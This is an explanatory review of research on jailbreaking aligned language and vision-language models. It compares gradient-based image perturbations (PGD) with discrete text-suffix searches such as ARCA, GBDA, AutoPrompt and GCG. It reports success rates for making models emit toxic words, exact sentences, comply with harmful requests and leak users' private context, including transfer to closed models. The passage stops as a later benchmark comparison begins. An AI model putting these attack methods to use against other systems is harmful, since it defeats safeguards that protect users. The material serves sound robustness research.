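# Why image attacks on aligned language models are easier than text attacks: continuous pixels, discrete tokens and what the difference shows

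## How do images and text enter a language model, and how does an attacker search each?

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, so a user can show it a photograph of a road sign and ask what the sign means. Images usually enter through a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pixels into vectors of numbers. Most widely used models are aligned, meaning that their developers train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 two research groups reported that they could get past these refusals with a computed image, and that computing the image took far less effort than computing text for the same purpose.

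There are two common explanations for why images are easier to attack than text. One is that pixel values vary smoothly and an image has a great many of them, whereas text comes in whole words. The other is that the model understands pictures differently from a person, and the attack exposes this. The first explanation concerns how inputs reach the model, which this section covers, and the second concerns what the model has learned.

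### From a photograph and a question to one sequence of vectors

Suppose the user sends the photograph and the question to Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The question goes through fewer steps than the photograph. A tokenizer, which is a fixed program, cuts it into tokens, each an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for the successor models. The model uses each token's index in the vocabulary to look up one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the vector of real numbers that represents the token inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B an embedding has 2,560 numbers. A person typing text can't set those numbers directly and can only choose one row of the table for each token.

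The photograph goes through more steps than the text, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them for this model. The vision encoder divides the 896 by 896 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces 4,096 patch vectors. Pooling reduces these to 256 vectors. A projector, often a single matrix multiplication, gives the image vectors the same length as the word embeddings so that the model can join them to the text sequence. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a linear layer that does this in an earlier Google model. The projected vectors are called soft tokens. They have the size of an embedding but need not match any entry in the vocabulary. The language model processes the soft tokens and word embeddings as one sequence and produces its answer one token at a time.

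Most current vision-language models have this encoder, projector and language model layout, according to *LRCP* (2026), though the details vary. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a small network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one soft token, and a second path that adds further image vectors at the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind removed the vision encoder from its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to map raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the embedding space. In all these designs, a slight change to a pixel slightly changes the soft tokens, and therefore the output probabilities. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes that a minority of models instead convert images into discrete units that resemble text tokens. In those models,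 the output no longer changes smoothly with the pixels.

### What alignment training changes

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the resulting base model follows instructions poorly and reproduces some of the toxicity in its data. Developers then align it, mostly with two techniques. Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes the model toward responses that human annotators prefer.

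Both techniques adjust the model's weights so that, after a harmful request, the opening tokens of a refusal become far more probable than those of a compliant answer, though the compliant answer keeps some probability. Neither technique changes the form of the input. In some early open models, the alignment did not involve images. MiniGPT-4, for example, connects a vision encoder to Vicuna, an aligned text model whose weights were frozen, and only the connecting module was trained.

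An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model behave as an attacker chooses. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. With an aligned model, attackers usually want a response that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Unlike the role-playing prompts people use to get chatbots to break their rules, an adversarial example need not make sense to a human reader. The attacks here are mostly white-box, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it.

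### The objective

Call the user's request q, the part of the input under the attacker's control x, and the output the attacker wants y, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_H. The model assigns each of these tokens a probability that depends on x, on q and on the tokens of y that came before. The attacker looks for the x that minimizes

L(x) = − [ log p(y₁ | x, q) + log p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, q, y₁ … y_{H−1}) ]

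The loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen output, y. If the model gives three chosen tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11, or about 3.1. Most of that comes from the second token, so the attacker can reduce the loss most by raising that token's probability. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce y.

Researchers choose different target text for y. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, sum the loss over a small set of harmful sentences. Carlini and colleagues target only the start of the response, because they found that a model that begins harmfully tends to continue harmfully. In either case, a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer, so papers separately report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests on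 which a stated judge finds the intended behaviour.

This formula is the same whether x is an image or a passage of text, and Qi and colleagues used the same loss and the same sentences for both kinds of attack. However, the methods an attacker can use to lower the loss differ between images and text.

### Searching pixels

The attacker runs the model forward to compute the loss, then works backward through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder to the pixels. This yields the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the image rises. An 896 by 896 image with three colour channels has about 2.4 million such values, and one backward pass computes the rate for all of them.

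The standard way to use these slopes is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of image classifiers. Adapted to the objective above, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π_S ( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient of the loss at that image. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, so every colour value moves by the same amount, the step size α. The minus sign moves the image in the direction that lowers the loss. Mądry and colleagues write a plus because their attacker wants to raise a classifier's loss on the correct label. S is the set of images the attacker may use, and Π_S moves any value outside this set to the nearest permitted one.

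S usually contains the images in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a perturbation budget, ε, written as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value that started at 100 can rise no higher than 108. If it has reached 107 and a gradient step of 2/255 raises it to 109, the projection brings it back to 108. Some attackers drop the budget and allow any valid image, since a user trying to defeat a model's refusals doesn't need to hide the changes.

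PGD follows a slope in small steps, so it could get stuck in a poor spot, especially on a function as complicated as a neural network. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different places, but the losses there were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This shows why attackers came to rely on PGD, but the result may not carry over to modern language models. The networks tested were far smaller and classified handwritten digits and small photographs.

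Pixels are discrete too, because a stored image holds whole levels from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats each pixel as a real number, solves the smooth problem and rounds at the end. Rounding degrades the attack only slightly because the levels are close together and in order, so level 108 is almost the same input as level 107.6. It matters much only when the changes to the image are very small, and a short search over neighbouring levels can then repair the damage.

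### Searching words

Vocabulary entries have no such ordering. As an example, consider a two-dimensional embedding space with five words, where the attacker's current text is the single word "river" at (0, 0). The loss at any point (a, b) is (a − 3)² + 6(b − 1)², a smooth function with its minimum at (3, 1).

| Word | Position | Loss at the word | Change in loss predicted by the slope at "river" |
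|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 0) | 15 | none |
| candle | (3, 3) | 24 | −54 |
| window | (6, 1) | 9 | −48 |
| garden | (−2, 1) | 25 | 0 |
| paper | (2, −2) | 55 | +12 |

The gradient at "river" is (−6, −12), so the loss falls as either coordinate rises. A PGD step of size 1 moves the point to (1, 1), where the loss is 4. But no word lies at (1, 1), and a text model accepts only words. The nearest word is "river" itself, so rounding to it returns the loss to 15.

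The attacker could postpone the rounding and take two more steps, reaching (3, 1), the bottom of the bowl, where the loss is zero. The word nearest that point is "candle", whose loss is 24, higher than at the start. The best word, "window", is further away, and neither attempt reaches it.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) show in *Prompt Waywardness* that the same problem arises there. Infinitely many points round to each word. They optimized continuous prompts for GPT-2, a text model from 2019, on five classification tasks while also pulling each prompt toward the embeddings of an unrelated text. On average, the resulting prompts rounded to nearly the same words as the unrelated text (the token overlap was 94% or more on four of the five tasks) and lost only around 2% of the accuracy of the best continuous prompt. Rounding removes whatever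 made those prompts work. The tasks were harmless, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, but an attacker who optimizes vectors and then rounds them to words faces the same obstacle.

Text attackers therefore use discrete search. They can't take a small step toward a word, but they can still use the gradient to rank words, because it estimates how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry were placed at each position in the text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use these estimates to shortlist single-token replacements. They then run the model on a sample from the shortlist to get each candidate's true loss, keep the best candidate and repeat.

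The last column of the table shows why the attacker has to try the candidates. "Candle" ranks first with a predicted drop of 54, but the loss starts at 15 and cannot go below zero. The slope is accurate only close to "river", and the other words are not close. When the attacker runs the model on the two leading candidates, "candle" raises the loss to 24 and "window" lowers it to 9, so the attacker keeps "window".

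These trials take most of the computation. Checking every single-token replacement in a 20-token passage with a vocabulary of 262,000 would take about 5.2 million runs of the model per round. The shortlist reduces this to a manageable number, but it may leave out the best replacement, and the search can miss changes that help only when two tokens are replaced together. Qi and colleagues estimated that their text attack, which used an earlier search of this kind, took roughly 12 times as much computation as their image attack.

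### Two explanations and what they predict

The interface explanation attributes all or most of the difference between image and text attacks to the mechanics above. Qi and colleagues call the visual input a weak link because it is continuous and high-dimensional. Carlini and colleagues give much the same reason for the ease of their image attacks, and Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, repeat it as the accepted view. Some support comes from gradient inversion, an attack unrelated to refusals that tries to reconstruct a model's private training data from the updates shared during training. *TIGER* (2026) reports that direct optimization has worked especially well there for images, while for text the optimized embeddings still have to become valid tokens and the methods often scale poorly. This fits the view that discreteness is an obstacle whatever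 the attacker's goal, but it does not show that discreteness is the only obstacle to defeating a refusal.

According to the concept explanation, image attacks are easy because the model's visual concepts differ from human ones, so changes that mean nothing to a person can move an image across a boundary the model uses. A concept here is an internal distinction that the model uses across many inputs. A model has a concept of a dog, for example, if the same internal difference between dogs and other animals affects how it captions photographs, answers questions about drawings and counts pets in a picture, whether or not that concept resembles a person's. Mądry and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2017, writing that imperceptible attacks show that models fail to learn the underlying concepts robustly. They made the remark while introducing a paper on image classifiers and did not compare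 images with text, so it cannot explain why images should be easier to attack than words.

The two views predict different results when someone changes the interface and leaves the rest of the model alone, for example by letting the attacker of a text-only model adjust the embeddings directly, even if the result doesn't match any real tokens. If the interface explanation is right, this attack should be about as easy as an image attack, even though the model's weights are the same as before. If the difference lies in concepts, and the model's verbal concepts are closer to human ones than its visual concepts are, then small changes to a word's embedding should leave its meaning mostly intact, and the model should still refuse most of the time.

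The other way is to make images discrete, so that the attacker has to choose from a fixed set of image tokens. If the interface explanation is right, image attacks should then become roughly as hard as text attacks in which the attacker controls a similar number of tokens. If the concept explanation is right, they should stay easier, because the model still processes the picture using the same distinctions, which are not the ones humans make.

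Both tests have confounds. The text model never received vectors that lie between words in training, so if an attack on embeddings succeeds, a defender of the concept explanation can attribute the success to unfamiliar input and maintain that the model handles real words soundly. Making images discrete normally requires a different encoder, which may represent different visual concepts. Making them discrete also reduces the number of values the attacker controls, so the test changes more than whether those values vary smoothly.

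Both explanations can also be partly true. Discreteness makes harmful inputs hard to find, but there may still be many of them. Carlini and colleagues suspected in 2023 that this was true of text, and conjectured that a better search would find attacks on aligned text models that the methods of the time had missed.

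## How much easier are image attacks on the same model?

In comparisons from 2023, image attacks beat text attacks by a wide margin on open models, but how wide depended on how success was defined and how good the text search was. In work from 2025 and 2026, small pixel changes still disrupt most open models almost every time, but success rates for making a model give one particular answer vary far more.

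### Making Vicuna produce a chosen word

Carlini and colleagues used both image and text attacks to try to make a model produce a particular toxic word or short phrase. Each attack started from a harmless conversation in a public dataset and had to get the phrase into the model's next reply. For the text attacks, they used ARCA and GBDA, the leading published search methods at the time, which could each choose up to 30 tokens, placed either before or after the user's question. The attacker could not alter the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so some fixed tokens always stood between the attack and the reply.

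On Vicuna, the aligned text model, the text attacks succeeded in 0 to 8% of cases. The best of them, ARCA, succeeded in 6% with its tokens before the question and 8% with them after. ARCA reached 84% on GPT-2, which is neither a chat model nor aligned, and 61% on a version of LLaMA (the Meta model from which Vicuna derives) that could chat but had no explicit alignment training. The low rates on Vicuna could mean that alignment had made the model robust, or that the search was too weak for a harder problem. Carlini and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, because on GPT-2 the text attacks missed most of the solutions that brute force had found.

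The image attacks used PGD, starting from random noise, with at most 500 steps and no effective limit on how much the pixels could change. The targets were LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter, which feeds visual information into the language model's internal layers. Every attack succeeded on every model. MiniGPT-4 gives the closest comparison with the text results because it contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna, on which at least 92% of the text attacks failed.

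The attacks succeeded 100% of the time on every model, so to compare the models, Carlini and colleagues also measured how far each image had moved from its starting point. Their measure, the ℓ2 distortion, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It averaged 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The attacker could change the image by any amount, but small changes were enough. On the usual scale, where colour values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.86 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image would change each value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale used to store images.

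Carlini and colleagues (2023) write that LLaVA is ten times more vulnerable than the other vision-language models, but the distortions they report differ by factors of about 3 to 4.5. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, cite that paper as showing that multimodal models are roughly an order of magnitude easier to break than text-only ones. The tenfold figure actually compares image attacks on different vision-language models.

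The test for success only checked whether the chosen word appeared anywhere in the reply. Carlini and colleagues read through a sample of the text results and found fewer than ten cases that the test had wrongly counted as successes, including one in which Vicuna followed an insult with a disclaimer that it was joking. These errors raise the score of the text attacks, so they can't explain why image attacks did better. A more serious limitation is that producing a rude word is a much smaller failure than helping with a dangerous request. The paper includes examples where an image led a model to answer requests it had otherwise refused, but gives no success rate for them.

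### The same loss for images and text on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack under more closely matched conditions. Their image and text attacks on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 minimized the same loss over the same 66 harmful sentences, for the same number of iterations. The image occupied 32 positions in the model's input, so the text attacker also got 32 tokens, which could form nonsense. The text attack used twelve times as much computation as the image attack, so its weaker result was not due to a lack of resources.

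They then tested whether the attack carried over to requests outside the 66 sentences. In the first test, they paired each attack with 40 harmful instructions, drew ten answers per instruction and judged the answers by hand. For the second test, they used 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the answers with two automatic classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful, or that showed at least one toxic attribute.

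| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice toward humanity | Toxic (Perspective) | Toxic (Detoxify) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 | 29.1 |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 | 61.4 |
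| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| Text, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 | 49.2 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because neither attacker had to keep the input looking normal. The image attack did better in every column, by 11 to 12 points on the toxicity benchmark and by 20 to 60 points on the hand-judged instructions. Against the most tightly limited image, the text attack did better on disinformation (68.9% against 58.9%) and about as well on the toxicity benchmark (54.8% against 53.6% by Perspective, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0). On violence and crime, the model complied less under the text attack than with no attack. The nonsense tokens may have shifted its answers from the instruction toward the subject of the 66 sentences, but the experiment does not test this.

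Some of the columns are based on very few instructions. The percentages closely match what 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories would give. If these counts are right, the text attack led on disinformation by 62 harmful answers to 53, out of 90, and the figures for malice toward humanity come from three instructions. Pooling all 400 answers on this assumption gives harmful rates of about 40% with no attack, 46% with the text attack, 67% with the most limited image and 82% with the unlimited one. By these estimates, the text attack had little effect on new instructions, although it clearly raised toxicity on the benchmark.

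MiniGPT-4 was also easy to attack, since it complied with about half of the disinformation and violence instructions when shown an ordinary image. Qi and colleagues repeated the image attack on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which they considered the best-aligned open language model of the time. The attack raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%. They did not run the text attack on that model.

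The difference between image and text attacks is clearest in the loss. Even with a budget of 16/255, the image attack reached a lower loss than the text attack. But the two attacks produced nearly equal amounts of toxic text on the benchmark, so the lower loss did not bring a proportionate increase in harm. Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees that image attacks are easier, and that better discrete optimization might narrow the gap.

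### A stronger text search

A better text search, the shortlist method of Zou and colleagues, appeared within weeks. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used it as the text baseline in a third comparison, *Image Hijacks*. They attacked the LLaMA-2-Chat version of LLaVA with images and with 32 tokens of text, leaving the image input empty for the text attack. Each attack had to work on user requests it had not been optimized for.

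They set three goals. The first was to make the model reply with one exact sentence whatever the user asked. The second was to make it copy the user's private context into a command that would send that context to the attacker. The third was an ordinary jailbreak, in which the model complies with harmful requests. They judged this by hand on 100 test requests.

| Attack on LLaVA | Exact sentence | Leak of context | Harmful requests |
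|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Text, 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

On harmful requests, the gap between text and image attacks nearly closed. Text reached 82%, ahead of the image with no limit and the images with budgets of 4/255 or less, but 8 to 10 points behind the images with budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. Qi and colleagues had suspected that a better search might narrow the gap. The unlimited image fell to 64%, which again shows that more control over the input does not always mean more harm. Bailey and colleagues looked at the failures and suggested that the image made the model produce the affirmative opening it was optimized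 for, but not go on to answer the request.

Images keep a large advantage in exact control, although the 13.5% exaggerates it. The attack counted as a success only if the whole reply matched the target sentence, and most replies to the text attack contained the sentence followed by extra tokens. The text attack did fail to leak the context, because its replies contained pieces of the command but not the user's data. These results fit the pattern in the loss curves from MiniGPT-4. Many different answers count as compliance with a harmful request, so an attacker can succeed with a moderately low loss. Reproducing one sentence exactly, for any user question, requires the model to give every token a probability close to 1, so fine adjustment of the input helps more.

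The text attack may also have had less room than Bailey and colleagues intended. They gave it 32 tokens to match the number they say LLaVA uses for one image, but that figure is for MiniGPT-4. Their results imply images of 224 by 224 pixels (a patch 60 pixels square covers 7% of the picture), which LLaVA's encoder cuts into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. LLaVA passes these on through a linear layer, so the image should have taken up 256 positions, eight times as many as the text. A longer text attack might have done better.

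The two attackers have different amounts of control even when their inputs are exactly the same length. A text attacker picks one vocabulary entry for each of 32 positions, whereas an image attacker on MiniGPT-4 adjusts about 150,000 colour values that feed into what are also 32 positions. None of the three comparisons separates the effect of having more values from the effect of being able to change them smoothly.

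Taken at face value, the 2023 experiments show the best image attack beating text attacks by about 10 to 100 percentage points on small open models. The gap was largest when the attacker wanted specific words and the text attack used an early search method, and smallest when any compliant answer would do and the text attack used the better search on LLaVA.

### Images against the open models of 2025 and 2026

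White-box image attacks still work on newer models. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes their success on the model used to compute them as near-perfect. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports strong white-box results against Qwen3-VL and Meta's Llama-4-Scout. One complete attack on Qwen3-VL took about 112 seconds on two workstation GPUs. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) argues that changes of 4/255 or less can make Qwen3-VL perceive something the attacker chose instead of what is in the picture. It tests this by asking the model four separate questions about each altered image, which is a stricter check than the word search of 2023.

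The success of an image attack depends closely on the model under attack. Bailey and colleagues found that images computed on LLaVA for the exact sentence never worked on BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model, and images computed on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. In the split-image study, success dropped sharply in every test on a different model. To find the reason, Lin and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 and found that shifting its weights by as little as 0.0002 was enough to undo an attack, so an image that works perfectly on one model lies in a very narrow region of success. Attacks sometimes transfer, though. The images that Qi and colleagues computed on InstructBLIP raised toxic output on MiniGPT-4 from 34.8% to 52.4%, possibly because both models use the same unmodified Vicuna.

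Success rates are lower when attackers want a particular answer and must keep the changes small. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models using gradients computed through the vision encoder only. They pushed the encoder's output for one photograph toward its output for an unrelated one, and a language model judged whether the resulting description matched the second photograph. With budgets between about 13/255 and 51/255, this succeeded 41 to 47% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26 to 30% on FastVLM, 9 to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Making the description wrong in any way succeeded 93 to 99.8% of the time on every model. Some of these successes may be due to chance, because the judge compared only two one-sentence descriptions, and two accurate descriptions of the same picture can differ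 in emphasis.

Quadrupling the budget did not improve the attack on Phi-3.5-Vision, which suggests that the pixel limit was not the obstacle. The attack did not use the language model, so a full white-box attack might do better. But on Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues report that optimizing through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds. This is one timing measurement, not a success rate, and the goal was harder than producing a single toxic word. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the 2023 attacks, which always succeeded within 500 steps.

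Liu and Lao most clearly distinguished disturbing a model's answer from making the model give a chosen one. For seven short target phrases, such as a web address or an advertising slogan, they computed images that pushed small groups of open models toward each phrase whatever the user asked. A separate pretrained network then converted each image into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots with a budget of 16/255. They asked the models harmless questions about the clean and altered versions and compared 6,615 pairs of answers.

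| Model | Wording clearly changed | Meaning substantially changed | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

A simple text comparison produced the first column of figures, and a language model judged the other two. Only 50 of the 6,615 altered answers contained anything related to the target phrase, and 2 contained the phrase itself. Both times, the target phrase was the web address and the model was Qwen2.5-VL. Liu and Lao describe the gap as about 90-fold, which fits the 66.4% figure. They also use that number for the 46.6% figure, where the gap is nearer 60-fold. They checked the judge against a second labeller, which they call human but which was another language model.

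The study is strong evidence that a changed answer is a poor measure of control, but weaker evidence about how hard control is. The optimizer worked on an intermediate image and never adjusted the final photographs against the models it was attacking. The pretrained network between the two had learned from other data and could easily lose the details of a phrase. Liu and Lao think it does, since answers often contained a word on the same subject as the target instead of the target itself. Their 0.76% therefore applies to this pipeline, and a direct white-box attack on the same photographs could score far higher.

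The zero for BLIP-2 also needs careful interpretation. Liu and Lao suggest that its Q-Former, a module that compresses the whole image into 32 vectors, may filter out the attack. However, MiniGPT-4 also uses a Q-Former, and Carlini and colleagues broke it every time by changing the image's pixels directly. Liu and Lao list the conversion network and a reduction in image size as other possible causes, but did not run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

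Part of the gap between disturbing a model's output and controlling it comes from the objective rather than the images. The loss scores each target token as if the model had already produced the ones before it. Suppose an attack on a ten-token target gives the first token a probability of 0.4 and each later token 0.99, while a refusal begins with probability 0.6. The loss is about 1.0 in total, or 0.1 per token, which looks like success. But a model that always picks the most probable token will refuse, so the high probabilities of the later target tokens have no effect. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) investigates such failures in current vision-language models, using 200 photographs, and traces the gap between optimization and the final answer to a single generation step.

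Neither Liu and Lao nor Zini and colleagues ran a text attack on the models they tested, so their figures show how image attacks perform on newer models but not whether text attacks with the same goals would have done better or worse.

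## Are aligned text models robust, or is text search weak?

ARCA and GBDA had success rates of 0 to 8% on Vicuna, which left open whether the model had no harmful text inputs of the permitted length or the search had missed them. If Vicuna had none, alignment training would have protected it far better against text than against images. If the search missed them, Vicuna was vulnerable to both, and attackers lacked a good enough search method for text.

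### Running the attacks on solved problems

Carlini and colleagues told these cases apart by running the text attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force. They took passages from Wikipedia, such as one ending in the word "Barack", put a sequence of N tokens in front of each, and recorded the next token GPT-2 produced. They tried every possible sequence of N tokens, or a million random ones when there were too many. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama", whatever comes before. But if the text in front opens a square bracket just before the name, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The researchers kept passages like this, where the output was almost but not completely fixed, and made the rarest output the target, so they knew at least one sequence that produced it.

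They then gave the attack the same passage and the same target, and let it choose the N tokens in front. The attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if it differed from the brute-force solution. A solution always existed, so every failure was due to the search.

Carlini and colleagues chose targets that appeared about once in a million sequences. They varied the length of the target and let the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, which gave eight sets of problems. They also gave the attacks extra tokens. With ten times the original number, for example, an attack on a 10-token problem could use 100 tokens. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

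| Tokens given to the attack on GPT-2 | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the original problem | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA, the stronger attack, missed the solution in nearly nine cases out of ten, and in more than two thirds even with ten times the tokens. Both methods largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, so Carlini and colleagues did not conclude that they were faulty. This task was much harder because the attacker's tokens had to control the output from a distance, with a fixed passage in between.

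Brute force scores 100% by construction, because the researchers kept only problems it had solved. Random guessing is still a useful comparison. If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses will find a solution about 63% of the time. That many runs is practical on GPT-2 but takes much more compute on a larger model, which is why Carlini and colleagues say they used only GPT-2.

### The conjecture and the limits of the test

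The brute-force test shows that a failed attack was weak evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show that any input could make Vicuna produce harmful output. Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that an improved text attack might be able to make an otherwise aligned language model produce harmful output. Their reasons were that text attacks were missing solutions that existed, and that image attacks had found sequences of soft tokens that make these models produce such output.

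The argument from soft tokens is the weaker of the two. Real tokens occupy only scattered points in the space that soft tokens can reach, so a vector between those points could elicit harmful output even if no real token does.

The test is also limited because it used GPT-2, a small model with no alignment training. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that an attack which fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This is a fair judgement on the attacks, but it gives little evidence about whether inputs that would work exist for the harder model. The targets were rare and harmless, like the closing bracket, and nobody had trained GPT-2 to avoid them. Alignment training works directly against the outputs an attacker wants. It could make a harmful reply much rarer than one in a million, or ensure that no input of a given length produces one. Only a successful attack on an aligned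 model could settle whether such inputs exist.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

That attack came in July 2023 from Zou and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, Carlini and Nasr. They called their shortlist search greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in the text each round and tries replacements there. GCG tries replacements across all positions, and both methods run the model the same number of times.

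Zou and colleagues gave every method 20 tokens and 500 rounds on two aligned models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They set three tasks. In the first, the model had to output a given harmful text, averaging 16 tokens, word for word. In the second, it had to comply with a harmful request, and each request had its own suffix (the computed text added after the request). In the third, they optimized a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

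| Model and method | Exact text | Separate suffix for each request | Shared suffix, unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-Chat, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

The exact-text column gives the clearest evidence that weak search had been the obstacle. GBDA failed every time, much as it had when Carlini and colleagues tried it on Vicuna. GCG succeeded 88% of the time on the same model, although its targets were much longer than the one to three tokens used in the earlier study. A small change in how the search picks candidates raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 25% to GCG's 88%, without increasing the number of candidates tried.

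The gap with the earlier study's 8% is even larger in the requests column, but part of the difference comes from the goal. Carlini and colleagues wanted a particular toxic phrase to appear after a harmless conversation. Zou and colleagues started from a request for harmful content and only needed the model to comply. Even AutoPrompt, then three years old, made Vicuna comply with 95% of the requests.

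On Llama-2-Chat, the shared 20-token suffix worked on 84% of unseen requests, while suffixes optimized separately for each request worked on 56%. This suggests that most requests have a suffix that works and that the separate searches missed many of them. The inference isn't exact, because the two sets of requests came from the same collection but were not identical. Still, the result is evidence about an aligned model roughly like the evidence brute force gave about GPT-2. The search for the shared suffix also used more computation, because it had to check its candidates on many requests.

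Alignment training did make some difference. With the same amount of search, both AutoPrompt and GCG did worse on Llama-2-Chat than on Vicuna in every column. A model can therefore be harder to attack with a given amount of search and still have inputs that make it produce harmful output.

Zou and colleagues also computed suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on closed models, whose gradients they didn't have. They counted an attempt as successful if any of several suffixes worked. GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%. Without an attack, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the high rate on GPT-3.5 may reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT outputs. Images computed on one open model have often failed completely on another, so text attacks may transfer better than image attacks, which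 white-box success rates don't measure.

These results confirmed the conjecture for the aligned open models of 2023. Text that defeats their refusals exists, and a moderately better search finds it. A lack of such text therefore can't explain why image attacks are easier.

### How much better has the search become?

Dozens of successors to GCG have appeared, and each paper tends to measure its gains with its own choice of models, targets and budget. In 2026, two groups compared the methods under fixed amounts of computation.

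In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran 14 search methods on four open models released between 2024 and 2026: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They ran each method three times per model on each of 15 harmful requests. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about as many as one original GCG attack uses. They then ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

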